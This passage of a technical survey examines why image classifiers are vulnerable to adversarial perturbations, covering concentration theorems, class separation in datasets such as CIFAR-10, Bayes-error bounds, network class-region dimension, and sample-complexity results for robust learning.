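where *U* is the highest density of the class. (The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct.) Now imagine a class that spreads evenly over 99% of the range of every value and never uses the last 1%. In 3,072 dimensions it occupies 0.99³⁰⁷² of the cube, so *U* is about 25 trillion. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 3, six times RobustBench's limit. Photographs avoid far more than 1% of the range. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, which rules out nearly all of the cube.

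The choice of distance matters as much as the density. For attacks that limit the maximum change, Shafahi and colleagues obtain the same formula. At 8/255, the limit in the most common attack on CIFAR-10, it is below zero for any density and so guarantees nothing. A tighter version uses the share of the cube that each label covers. With ten classes, each spread evenly over its own tenth, it guarantees only that at least 13% of images are misclassified or vulnerable at 8/255. A classifier that depends only on whether the first value exceeds ½ shows why Euclidean distance and maximum change give such different results. Changing that value by 0.5 fools the classifier on every input. This change is small in Euclidean distance, since two random points in this cube are typically 22.6 apart, but it is half the full range of a single value.

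### Data that occupy little space

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) start from robustness rather than from the density premise. They prove that if some classifier is robust, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a set of exponentially small volume. They call such a class "concentrated", which can be confusing because "concentration of measure" refers to probability that is spread out. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clearer term "localised".

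The proof uses the safe part of a class's region, the points more than ε from its edge. In high dimension, this part has only a tiny share of the region's volume. Shrinking the radius of a unit ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% leaves only 0.99³⁰⁷² of its volume, and the Brunn–Minkowski theorem shows that no other shape inside the ball keeps a larger share. An astute classifier is therefore possible only if almost all of the class lies inside a very small volume.

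Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes may occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be mostly separated. Each class *k* must have a set *Sₖ* that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. The sets can overlap, as long as little probability lies in the overlap. Under this condition, some classifier has an error under attack of at most δ + γ. When δ and γ are zero, the condition reduces to *r*-separated data.

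Their main example is on the sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues' theorem seems strongest. One class surrounds a point *P*, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A classifier that places its boundary at distance 0.1 from *P* loses 10% of the small class to attacks of size 0.01 and almost none of the large one, so its astuteness is about 95% when the classes are equally common. In 3,072 dimensions, moving the boundary out to 0.8 works much better. Nearly all of the large class lies close to the equator, about 1.57 from *P*, so astuteness is nearly 100% even against attacks of size 0.6. The theorem does not contradict this, because the density of the small class has no upper limit, which makes the theorem's probability guarantee vacuous.

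High dimension helps the classifier here by keeping the large class far from *P*. High dimension therefore does not force vulnerability without an assumption about how the data lie in the space.

Another argument relies on concentration but allows images to occupy little volume. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that a smooth generator turns a code, which is a list of Gaussian random numbers, into an image. The images may then form a thin surface in the cube, but the codes still concentrate. If a classifier uses ten labels equally often, at least 62% of codes lie within 0.5 of a code with another label. If the generator never stretches distances by more than a factor *L*, the corresponding images differ by at most 0.5*L*, so how damaging this is depends on *L*. The assumption of a continuous generator also rules out gaps between classes, which would allow robustness, because such a generator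 produces a connected set of images.

### What happens when the resolution rises

Image datasets that differ in dimension usually also differ in content. Shafahi and colleagues separated the two by enlarging handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a *b* × *b* block of identical pixels. This multiplies the dimension by *b*² and every Euclidean distance by *b*. The original classifier, applied to the block averages, gives the same labels as before, and fooling it takes a perturbation *b* times as long, so its robustness relative to the distances between images is unchanged. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution, not the dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find such a simple setting inconclusive, because real images gain detail when their resolution rises.

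They therefore began with large photographs and shrank them. Their three datasets show vegetable seeds in 15 classes, dishes in 30 classes, and synthetic images whose class is the generator that made them. They first measured localisation. For each class they drew the smallest box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed

$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{n}.$$

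The volume is thus e^(−λ*n*). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. Even with λ at 0.80, the volume is only about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. At a volume of e^(−λ*n*), Shafahi and colleagues' cube theorem gives a guarantee only if πγ exceeds λ, where γ is the average squared change per value. In their attacks, πγ was at most about 0.0003 for typical networks, which is thousands of times too small.

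The exact values of λ are less reliable than the conclusion. A box around a few hundred images in thousands of dimensions is flat and has no volume, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated at least 30,000 altered copies per class by flipping, cropping, rotating and filtering. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample. The volume of the box therefore depends partly on which alterations they chose. But the concentration theorems fail by such a wide margin that they would still fail with a much larger box.

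They then attacked 192 networks, covering four architectures, four kinds of training or defence and four resolutions for each dataset. They measured the average squared change needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Higher resolution reduced the change needed. For the most robust network on the food images, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it fell from 0.000316 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.0000568 at 400 by 400, which means the typical change per pixel value fell from about 4.5/255 to 1.9/255.

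The trend reverses when the perturbation is measured by its total Euclidean length. The required length grew from about 2.0 to 5.2 because the larger image has 39 times as many values. An attacker limited to a fixed Euclidean length would therefore find the high-resolution network harder to fool. If the extra pixels had been copies, the required length would have grown by a factor of 6.25. The networks therefore did become more fragile relative to the size of the images, but by less than the squared changes suggest.

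The trend also doesn't show that dimension is the cause. The number of training images stayed the same while each image grew 39-fold, so the networks may have had too few examples for the harder task. Some of the networks were built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and these resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels. CLIP itself therefore received inputs of the same dimension whether the original images were 256 or 400 pixels wide. Yet between those two sizes, the squared change that the network tolerated without a defence still fell by 45% on the food images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and data or from the networks' architecture.

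### How far apart image classes are

Localised classes allow robustness if they are also far enough apart, which for an attack of size *r* means more than 2*r*. Yang and colleagues searched four existing datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels. The distance between two images was the largest difference in any pixel value. The datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in nine broad classes.

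| Dataset | Usual attack size *r* | Needed, 2*r* | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a handful of bad examples. SVHN contains one image twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and a pair of similar images, one of them mislabelled. Restricted ImageNet has three duplicated images labelled as both cat and dog, and two other very noisy examples. Without these examples, the margins range from about 1.5 times the necessary distance for SVHN to 18 times for Restricted ImageNet.

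Yang and colleagues express the nearest-class rule, which is astute on separated data, through scores that change smoothly. For each class *i*, with inputs *X*⁽ⁱ⁾, define

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,X^{(i)}\big)$$

and choose the class with the lowest score. A perturbation of size *r* changes each score by at most 1, which cannot close the gap of more than 2 between the right class and any other. On the line with + below 0.25 and − above 0.5, at *r* = 0.1, the input 0.2 has scores of 0 and 3. An attacker who moves it to 0.3 changes them to 0.5 and 2, and the answer is still +.

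The construction uses the distance to every possible image of a class, but a learner has only a sample of those images. If the full classes are replaced with training images, the construction becomes the one-nearest-neighbour rule, whose success depends on how close an input is to training images of its own class. The table doesn't give that distance, so it bears on whether a robust classifier exists but not on whether one can be learned from 50,000 images.

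Yang and colleagues tested whether a neural network can represent a robust classifier for the measured images. They trained networks on both the training and test images of CIFAR-10 and reached 100% accuracy, and 99.99% under attacks of size 0.031. The architecture is evidently large enough to label the benchmark's own images robustly, but the result doesn't show that such a network would classify new images reliably.

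A sample can be separated even when its distribution is not, as with the Gaussian features of Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose that for each CIFAR-10 test image, the images of other classes close enough to conflict with it have a combined probability of one in a million. Each test image would then have about a 95% chance of having no conflict among the 50,000 training images. The search would still find conflicts for about 500 of the 10,000 test images, but it found none. If conflicting images were a thousand times rarer, the search would probably find none, yet the distribution might not allow a robust classifier. Yang and colleagues argue correctly that conflicts too rare to appear in the test set do not prevent high astuteness on that test set, but this is weaker than claiming that the distribution allows a robust classifier.

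### Estimates of a cap from label uncertainty

By contrast, Zhang and Sun (2024) estimate in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each value by up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. The best certified accuracy for changes of that size rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and they take this slow progress as a sign that certified training is approaching a limit set by the data.

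Their argument starts from the fact that photographs can be ambiguous. For example, a picture may look like a cat but show the back of a dog. A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), cites CIFAR-10H, in which human annotators gave uncertain labels to more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. But ambiguity alone causes little error. Zhang and Sun estimate that the Bayes error is between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Their cap for CIFAR-10 is about a third below perfect accuracy, and most of that gap comes from the step that adds the attacker.

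That step requires a probability density for each class. They estimate it with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each image and averages the bumps. They then blur the density over all perturbations of size *r* and give each point its more probable label. They count all the blurred inputs within *r* of a change of label as errors. For the remaining inputs, only the probability of the less likely label counts as error. In the worked example with 10% wrong labels and *r* = 0.05, this procedure gives a cap of 0.81, which equals *A*\*.

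The procedure does not always give a valid cap. On the line with + below 0.25 and − above 0.5, it gives a cap of 98.1% at *r* = 0.1, although the classifier that switches at 0.375 has an astuteness of 1. This happens because the procedure blurs the inputs by *r* and then removes blurred inputs within *r* of the boundary, which counts part of the attack twice. Separated classes can therefore appear to have an unavoidable error.

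The density estimate probably matters more on real images. Yang and colleagues in effect give each image a bump of zero width, so classes overlap only where two images nearly coincide. Zhang and Sun give each image a bump of positive width, so classes can overlap even where the sample has no images. Different images lie far apart in 3,072 dimensions, and the sample contains little information about the space between them, so the estimated overlap there depends on the assumed width of the bumps. Wider bumps produce more overlap and a lower cap. Neither group measures the overlap of the true classes, which is why Yang and colleagues can report ample separation and Zhang and Sun a loss of nearly a third from the same dataset.

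One of the networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined keeps 71.07% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and its astuteness at 2/255 cannot be lower than at 8/255. The cap of 67.49% at 2/255 could therefore hold only if the standard attacks miss many vulnerable images even at four times that radius. That is possible, since surviving an attack does not prove that an image is robust, but the cap looks like an underestimate. The Bayes error still contributes to the distribution shortfall, and ambiguous images do reduce astuteness somewhat, but the evidence does not support a loss of a third at 2/255.

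### The dimension of a network's classes

If the data occupy little space, vulnerability may come from how much of the input space a network assigns to each class. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all the inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, they sample from this set by starting with random noise and adjusting it in small steps until the probability passes 0.9.

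They measure dimension mainly by the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The participation ratio is *d* when the variance is equal in *d* directions and zero in the rest. It is about 10 for natural images of one CIFAR-10 class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the network's set for that class. A second method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gives about 20 for the natural images and at least 500 for the network's set. On ImageNet, where each photograph has 150,528 values, the participation ratio is about 20 for natural images and more than 130,000 for the network's set.

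Salvatore and colleagues propose that this mismatch causes adversarial examples. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to any given image, so a short step should reach it. In a simplified model they replace a class by an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions in a space of *D*. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is then roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

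where *R* is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. With *D* = 3,072, it is about 500 when *d* is small, and a tenth of that or less when the ellipsoid fills the space. Even so, the remaining distance is longer than an attack. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3, so the model explains why the sets are relatively close, not why they are within an attacker's reach.

If the proposal is right, more robust networks should have sets of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and the average dimension fell as robustness rose. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250. As the dimension fell, the distance from random noise to the set grew. Distances from natural images were similar but slightly shorter. Samples from most sets look like noise to a person, but a few from the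 most robust networks show a recognisable horse, dog or deer. The trends also appeared in ImageNet networks.

The way of sampling accounts for part of these results. A million images of pure noise in *D* = 3,072 dimensions would themselves have a participation ratio of about

$$\frac{D}{1+D/10^6}\approx 3{,}063.$$

The figure of 3,060 may therefore mainly reflect that a standard network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, so the samples are still noise. The less a sample has to move, the more of the noise's dimension it keeps, so the method itself produces some of the link between dimension and distance. The threshold of 0.9 also treats the networks unequally. Standard networks often exceed 95% confidence on natural images, whereas robust ones typically have 60% to 70% confidence on the images they classify correctly. For a robust network, the set therefore excludes many ordinary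 photographs of the class and is harder to reach.

A classifier can also be robust when its class regions have a high dimension. The nearest-class rule for separated data divides the whole cube among the classes, so its regions have all 3,072 dimensions, and its astuteness is 1. Astuteness depends on where the boundaries lie near actual images, while most of a region's volume lies among patterns that no camera would produce. One of the 18 networks has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, against 0% for the standard network, yet its set for frogs has a participation ratio of 3,016.

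The 18 networks differ in training method, architecture and data as well as in dimension, so we cannot tell from the correlation whether lower dimension produces robustness or adversarial training produces both. Training networks to lower the dimension directly would be a better test of cause, but nobody had done this with any of the 18. The comparison is still relevant to the role of the data, because the natural images are the same for every network and have few dimensions, while the dimension of the sets varies more than tenfold depending on how the networks were trained.

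## Too few samples: what can be proved

A robust classifier for natural images seems to exist, since the images occupy little of the input space and different classes lie well apart. A learner still has to find that classifier from a finite sample. The theorems on sample size concern families of distributions whose members the learner must tell apart. In each family below, every member has a nearly perfect robust classifier, and researchers have worked out how many examples learning takes with and without an attacker.

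### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* studies two spherical Gaussian classes in *d* dimensions, with means θ and −θ that the learner does not know. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, so its length is about √*d*. Each coordinate of an input has noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a small constant times *d*^(1/4). The attacker can change each coordinate by up to *r*.

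The learner multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results:

$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

It then labels a new input *x* by the sign of the score ⟨*w*, *x*⟩, the sum of the products of their coordinates. The estimate *w* equals θ plus noise of size σ/√*n* in each coordinate. For a new + example the score averages about *d*, and it varies with a standard deviation of about

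$$\sigma\sqrt d\,\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}.$$

If σ is a small enough multiple of *d*^(1/4), this is well below *d* even with *n* = 1, so a single training example gives an accurate classifier.

The attacker does most damage by moving every coordinate by *r* against the sign of its weight. If the coordinates of θ are themselves draws from a standard normal distribution, this lowers the score by

$$r\,\|w\|_1=r\sum_i|w_i|\approx 0.8\,r\,d\,\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}.$$

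Noise in the weights raises the score about as often as it lowers it, so most of it cancels when the classifier adds up the products of weights and inputs. It does not cancel in the sum of the weights' absolute values, which determines how far an attacker can move the score by changing every coordinate slightly. The estimated weights can therefore be good enough for accuracy and still far too noisy for robustness.

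With *d* = 100 million, σ = 50 and *r* = 0.25, the formulas give these error rates:

| Training examples | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 75% |
| 110 | practically 0 | 12% |
| 120 | practically 0 | 0.2% |

About 117 examples bring the error under attack down to 1%. In general, *n* must be at least on the order of *r*²σ², which is *r*²√*d* when σ is as large as the theorem allows. The constants are small. With 10,000 dimensions and σ = 5, three examples are enough. Defending against attacks smaller than about ¼*d*^(−1/4) requires no extra examples.

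A cleverer learner cannot avoid most of this cost. After *n* examples, the best guess for θ is a vector *z* whose coordinates have a standard deviation of √(*n*/(σ² + *n*)). Given the training data, new + examples follow a Gaussian centred on *z*, and new − examples follow the same Gaussian centred on −*z*. If no coordinate of *z* exceeds *r* in size, the attacker can subtract *z* from every + input and add it to every − input. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, and no classifier trained on that sample can expect to be right more than half the time. The expected error under attack of any learning algorithm is therefore at least

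$$\frac12\Pr\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\|v\|_\infty\le r\Big],$$

where *v* is a vector of *d* standard normal numbers. In the example with 100 million dimensions, four training examples leave every learner with an expected error of at least 48%. For large *d*, the bound stays near one half until *n* reaches the order of *r*²√*d*/log *d*. The logarithm enters because the largest of *d* normal numbers grows like √(log *d*).

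The attack in this proof depends on the sample but not on the algorithm. One fixed shift per class fools the classifiers that different algorithms learn from the same data, much as adversarial examples for one neural network often fool another.

A classifier that uses the true θ as its weights makes almost no errors under these attacks, so the distribution shortfall is close to zero. The low astuteness comes from the sample, and no algorithm could do better across the family. Real images could be easier if the noise is smaller than *d*^(1/4), or if the learner starts with information about θ, for example through the architecture of a network.

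### When rounding removes the cost

The same paper has a second family in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite typical patterns, and each coordinate of an input matches its class pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ is about *d*^(−1/4). One example is again enough for accuracy. A linear classifier needs about √*d* examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand attacks of about size τ, and no linear classifier can withstand attacks larger than 3τ.

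Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so the classifier learned from one example becomes robust without more data. The need for √*d* examples therefore came from using linear classifiers rather than from the data.

MNIST digits are almost black and white, which makes them a natural test of this idea. Replacing a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy. With this layer, ordinary training alone came close to the best published robustness against changes of 0.1 per pixel. The original architecture could have learned the thresholding filters, and adversarial training on MNIST does produce them. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the thresholding layer made no significant difference.

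On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified all the training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, its test accuracy was about 87%. On MNIST, test accuracy under attack was about 90%, close to the training figure. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off at a much smaller sample size than accuracy under attack did.

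As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the network was large enough, and the optimiser good enough, to achieve a perfect robust fit to the CIFAR-10 training images. A different learner might still do better on the test images with the same 50,000 training examples, since changing the architecture greatly reduced the number needed on MNIST.

### Separated classes and linear classifiers

The Gaussian classes overlap, but the classes in image datasets appear to be separated. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri therefore studied data on which some linear classifier has an astuteness of 1 (*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, 2020).

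For ordinary learning, a classical result bounds the error of the maximum-margin classifier, which places a flat boundary as far as possible from the training points of both classes. Let ρ be the diameter of the data divided by the distance from the best boundary to the nearest input. With *n* training points, the expected ordinary error is at most a constant times ρ²/*n*, in any number of dimensions. Under attack, the error can grow with the dimension *d*. For every learner and every *n*, some distribution with ρ only slightly above 20 gives an expected error under attack of at least a constant times *d*/*n*, whether the attack is measured by Euclidean distance or by maximum change.

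In the difficult distributions, the classes are just far enough apart for a classifier to withstand attacks of size *r*. Only one flat boundary is astute, because any tilt or shift brings it within *r* of some input. To locate that boundary, a learner must see inputs near the edges of the classes, and the number of samples it needs grows with the dimension. Ordinary accuracy requires only one of the many boundaries that separate the classes.

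When there is room to spare, the dimension disappears again. Surround every input with a ball of radius *r*, and suppose that a flat boundary can still keep a distance γ from all these balls. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then use an adversarial version of the perceptron, a simple method for learning linear classifiers:

1. Start with all the weights *w* at zero.
2. For each training example (*x*, *y*), find the perturbed input *z* within *r* of *x* that has the worst score. For a linear classifier a formula gives this point.
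3. If *w* labels *z* wrongly, add *yz* to *w*.

The expected error under attack is at most a constant times (*D*/γ)²/*n*, where *D* is the diameter of the data including the balls. The number of examples needed depends on the margin that remains after the attack, not on *d*.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that earlier bounds for Gaussian classes rely on the lowest achievable error being higher under attack than without one. Here that error is zero in both cases, so a higher minimum error cannot explain why robust learning needs more training examples.

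The theorem applies only when a flat boundary separates the classes with a wide enough gap on both sides. CIFAR-10's classes are more than three times as far apart as robustness to an attack of 8/255 requires, but linear classifiers do poorly on them, so this distance doesn't show that the theorem applies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the upper bound to kernel machines, which draw a flat boundary after transforming the inputs. The bound then depends on the gap after the transformation, which we can't determine from the distances between the original images.

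### A rule that only the robust learner needs

For linear classifiers the extra cost is at most proportional to the dimension. Prach and Lampert construct a family in which it is exponential.

Each input has *d* coordinates. The first *d* − 1 are independent coin flips between +1 and −1, so together they specify one corner of a hypercube. A rule φ, which can be any function, assigns each corner a label of +1 or −1. The last coordinate is δφ(*x*₁, …, *x*_{d−1}), where δ is a tiny positive number, so the sign of the last coordinate is the label.

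Whatever φ is, a classifier that returns the sign of the last coordinate is always right, and the learner needs no data to find it. A robust classifier also exists for every φ. It rounds the large coordinates to +1 or −1 and looks up the label that φ gives to the resulting corner, so no perturbation smaller than 1 can change its answer.

Without knowing φ, however, the learner cannot construct this classifier. An attacker can set the last coordinate to zero with a change of size δ, which leaves only the corner to go by. If the corner appeared in the training sample, the learner may know its label. If it did not, the training labels reveal nothing about it, because φ is arbitrary. Averaged over all rules, any learner is then right exactly half the time. A new input falls on one of the training corners with probability at most *n*/2^(*d*−1), so the average error under attack is at least

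$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{n}{2^{d-1}}\right)=\frac12-\frac{n}{2^d}.$$

Prach and Lampert set *d* = ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 7, which keeps this error above 49% for every *n*. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10's, *n* = 50,000, the logarithm rounds up to 16, so *d* is 23. The hypercube then has 2²² = 4,194,304 corners, of which the sample covers at most 1.2%. The average error under attack is at least

$$\frac12-\frac{50{,}000}{8{,}388{,}608}\approx 49.4\%.$$

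Every learner therefore performs close to chance under attack, although the accurate classifier is trivial and a perfectly robust one exists. The best a learner can do is memorise the corners it has seen and guess the rest. To reduce its error to 10%, it would have to see 80% of the corners, which takes about 6.75 million examples. Each additional dimension doubles that number.

The theorem requires exponentially many examples only if φ has no pattern. If φ were the majority vote of the large coordinates, a linear classifier could learn it from far fewer. Labels of photographs do have patterns, since images of the same object resemble one another, so the theorem cannot establish how many photographs a robust learner needs. The tiny coordinate is a more realistic assumption than a patternless φ, since Prach and Lampert find directions in CIFAR-10 that have very little variance but still predict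 the label.

They also prove that an exponential number of examples is always enough. Suppose that all inputs lie in the cube [0, 1]ᵈ and that some classifier is perfectly robust to a maximum change of δ, where δ now stands for any attack size. If

$$n\ge 37\,\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d,$$

the one-nearest-neighbour rule has an expected astuteness of at least 99% at radius δ/2.

To see why, we can divide the cube into ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ cells with sides no longer than δ. Two inputs in the same cell are at most δ apart, while inputs of different classes are at least 2δ apart. If a test input shares its cell with a training input, an attack of size δ/2 cannot bring it closer to the other class than to that training input. The attack can therefore succeed only if the test input's cell contains no training input. Suppose an input falls in a given cell with probability *p*. The probability that the cell contains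 the test input but none of the *n* training inputs is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most 1/(*en*) for any *p*. Adding this up over all the cells gives at most ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ/(*en*), and 100/*e* is just under 37.

Guaranteeing robustness at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would require δ = 16/255 and, by the formula, more than 10³⁷⁰⁰ images. But empty cells matter only if images can fall into them, so the argument still holds if we count only the cells that the distribution can reach. For photographs, there are far fewer of these than there are cells in the whole cube.

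### Learning on every distribution

Each of these results concerns a specially chosen family. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, we instead fix a class *H* of classifiers and look for a sample size that is enough on every distribution. A sample size is enough if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the learned classifier's error is at most ε above that of the best classifier in *H*, where δ is now a small failure probability. In the robust version, both errors are measured under attack.

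The usual measure of the complexity of *H* is its VC dimension *v*, the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in *H* can label in every possible way. For example, suppose *H* contains the classifiers on a line that label inputs + to the right of a threshold and − to the left. They can give a single input either label, but they can never label the left of two inputs + and the right one −, so *v* = 1. Linear classifiers in *d* dimensions have a VC dimension of *d* + 1.

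The dual VC dimension *v*\* reverses the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in *H* for which every combination of answers occurs at some input. With two thresholds, no input lies to the right of the higher one and to the left of the lower one, so *v*\* is also 1. In general *v*\* is less than 2^(*v*+1), and for some classes it is nearly that large. For linear classifiers it is only proportional to *v*.

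A proper learner always returns a classifier from *H*, while an improper learner may return anything, such as a majority vote of several classifiers from *H*. In ordinary learning, this distinction has little effect on the number of examples needed. If some classifier in *H* makes no errors, about (*v* + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, and a proper learner that picks any classifier in *H* that fits the training data needs at most a logarithmic factor more.

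Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) adapts empirical risk minimisation to robust learning by choosing the classifier in *H* with the fewest training errors under worst-case perturbation. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that RERM, like every other proper learner, can fail even when the VC dimension is 1.

The construction starts with 3*m* inputs whose perturbation balls do not overlap. For every choice of *m* of these inputs, *H* contains a classifier that outputs + everywhere except at one point near each chosen input. No two classifiers share such a point, so at most one classifier outputs − at any given point, and the VC dimension is at most 1. An attacker can fool each classifier on its *m* chosen inputs and on no others.

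Now suppose the data are spread evenly over 2*m* of the inputs, all with the label +, and the learner gets *m* examples. A proper learner can choose a classifier that is vulnerable only at inputs outside the sample. But at least half of those inputs belong to the distribution, and the learner cannot tell which. On average, then, at least *m*/2 of the classifier's *m* vulnerable inputs belong to the distribution, so the average error under attack is at least a quarter. Yet some classifier in *H* has no vulnerable inputs among the 2*m*. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every *m* into a single class for which no sample size is enough for a proper learner.

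An improper learner succeeds easily here because it can return the classifier that always predicts +. This classifier is perfectly astute on all these distributions but is not in *H*.

### Why RERM's failure is algorithmic

In that construction, the difficult distribution changes with the sample size. A variation shows that RERM can also fail on one fixed distribution, no matter how large the sample.

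Let the inputs be points (*x*, 0) with *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1, all labelled +. The attacker can raise the second coordinate to any height up to *r* but cannot change *x*. Each finite set *F* of numbers between 0 and 1 has a different height assigned to it. The class *H* contains the classifier "always +" and, for each *F*, a classifier *h_F* that outputs − at the height assigned to *F* above every *x* outside *F*, and + everywhere else. *H* has VC dimension 1, because no two classifiers output − at the same point.

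Suppose the training inputs form the set *S*. Both "always +" and *h_S* classify every perturbed training example correctly, so RERM may return either. If it returns *h_S*, the attacker can fool the classifier on every new input, no matter how many training examples there were.

Here *A*\* is 1 because "always +" is astute, while the limit *L* for this version of RERM is 0. The algorithm shortfall is therefore 1, and the distribution and sample shortfalls are both 0. A different choice among the classifiers that fit the sample would remove the whole loss without any new data. In the construction of Montasser and colleagues, RERM would eventually succeed on any one distribution given more data, but no single sample size is enough for every distribution. That failure is also due to the algorithm, because an improper learner does have such a sample size.

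These classes are artificial because each classifier is vulnerable at its own set of points, which no training example reveals. Linear classifiers do not behave this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the VC dimension of linear classifiers stays at *d* + 1 when one counts errors under attack, so RERM works for these classifiers.

### A vote over subsamples

Voting removes the weakness in the example. If RERM trains on many different subsamples, each run returns a classifier with its own bad height. Whichever height the attacker chooses, only one classifier is wrong there.

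In 2019, Montasser and colleagues had already used a vote among classifiers to prove that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable. Their learner runs RERM on groups of about *v* training examples. A boosting algorithm then gives more weight to the perturbed inputs that earlier classifiers mislabelled, until at least five ninths of the votes are right at every perturbed training input. The number of examples in their guarantee is proportional to *v* · *v*\*/ε, up to logarithms, so it can grow exponentially with *v*.

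In August 2026, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* removed the exponential factor. Its learner uses bagging, which trains the same method on many random samples drawn with replacement from the training data and takes a majority vote. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reached the same result independently with a different vote. Each training run uses a random subset that keeps every example with probability ½. When some classifier in *H* is perfectly astute, the number of examples needed is of the order of

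$$\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

When none is, Hanneke and Shaeiri replace ε by ε² and use extra data to learn how large a majority the vote should require. For every kind of perturbation, both rates match those of ordinary learning up to a constant.

In their proof for the perfectly astute case, Hanneke and Shaeiri run RERM on each of the 2ᵐ subsets of *m* training examples and let the resulting classifiers vote. To estimate the error on new data, they leave out one example at a time, let the classifiers trained on subsets of the others vote, and check whether an attacker can fool the vote on the example left out. They prove that the number of examples on which the attacker succeeds, *q*, is at most 60*v*, however large *m* is.

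For each of the *q* examples, let *zᵢ* be a perturbed input on which the vote without example *i* is wrong. Half of all the subsets omit example *i*, and at least half of their classifiers mislabel *zᵢ*. So at least a quarter of all 2ᵐ classifiers mislabel *zᵢ*, and the average classifier mislabels at least *q*/4 of these *q* points. At least one sixteenth of the classifiers must therefore mislabel *q*/5 points or more, since otherwise the average would be below *q*/4.

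The other half of the argument counts patterns of errors. A class of VC dimension *v* can produce only a limited number of patterns on *q* fixed points, at most (*eq*/*v*)ᵛ when *q* is at least *v*. Some single pattern with at least *q*/5 errors must therefore come from at least

$$\frac{2^m}{16\,(eq/v)^v}$$

subsets. But if a subset contains example *i*, RERM fits all perturbations of that example, so its classifier is right at *zᵢ*. Every subset that produces the pattern must omit all the examples on which the pattern has an error. There are at most 2^(*m*−*q*/5) such subsets. Comparing the two counts gives

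$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^v.$$

The left side grows exponentially with *q* and the right side only as a power of *q*, so *q* cannot be large. With *v* = 1 and *q* = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610.

A new example is statistically no different from the one left out, so the expected error under attack is at most 60*v*/*m*. With *v* = 1, 6,000 examples guarantee an expected error of at most 1%. The constant 60 is larger than necessary, and Hanneke and Shaeiri did not try to minimise it. They obtain the high-probability guarantee by also voting over classifiers trained on successively longer parts of the sample.

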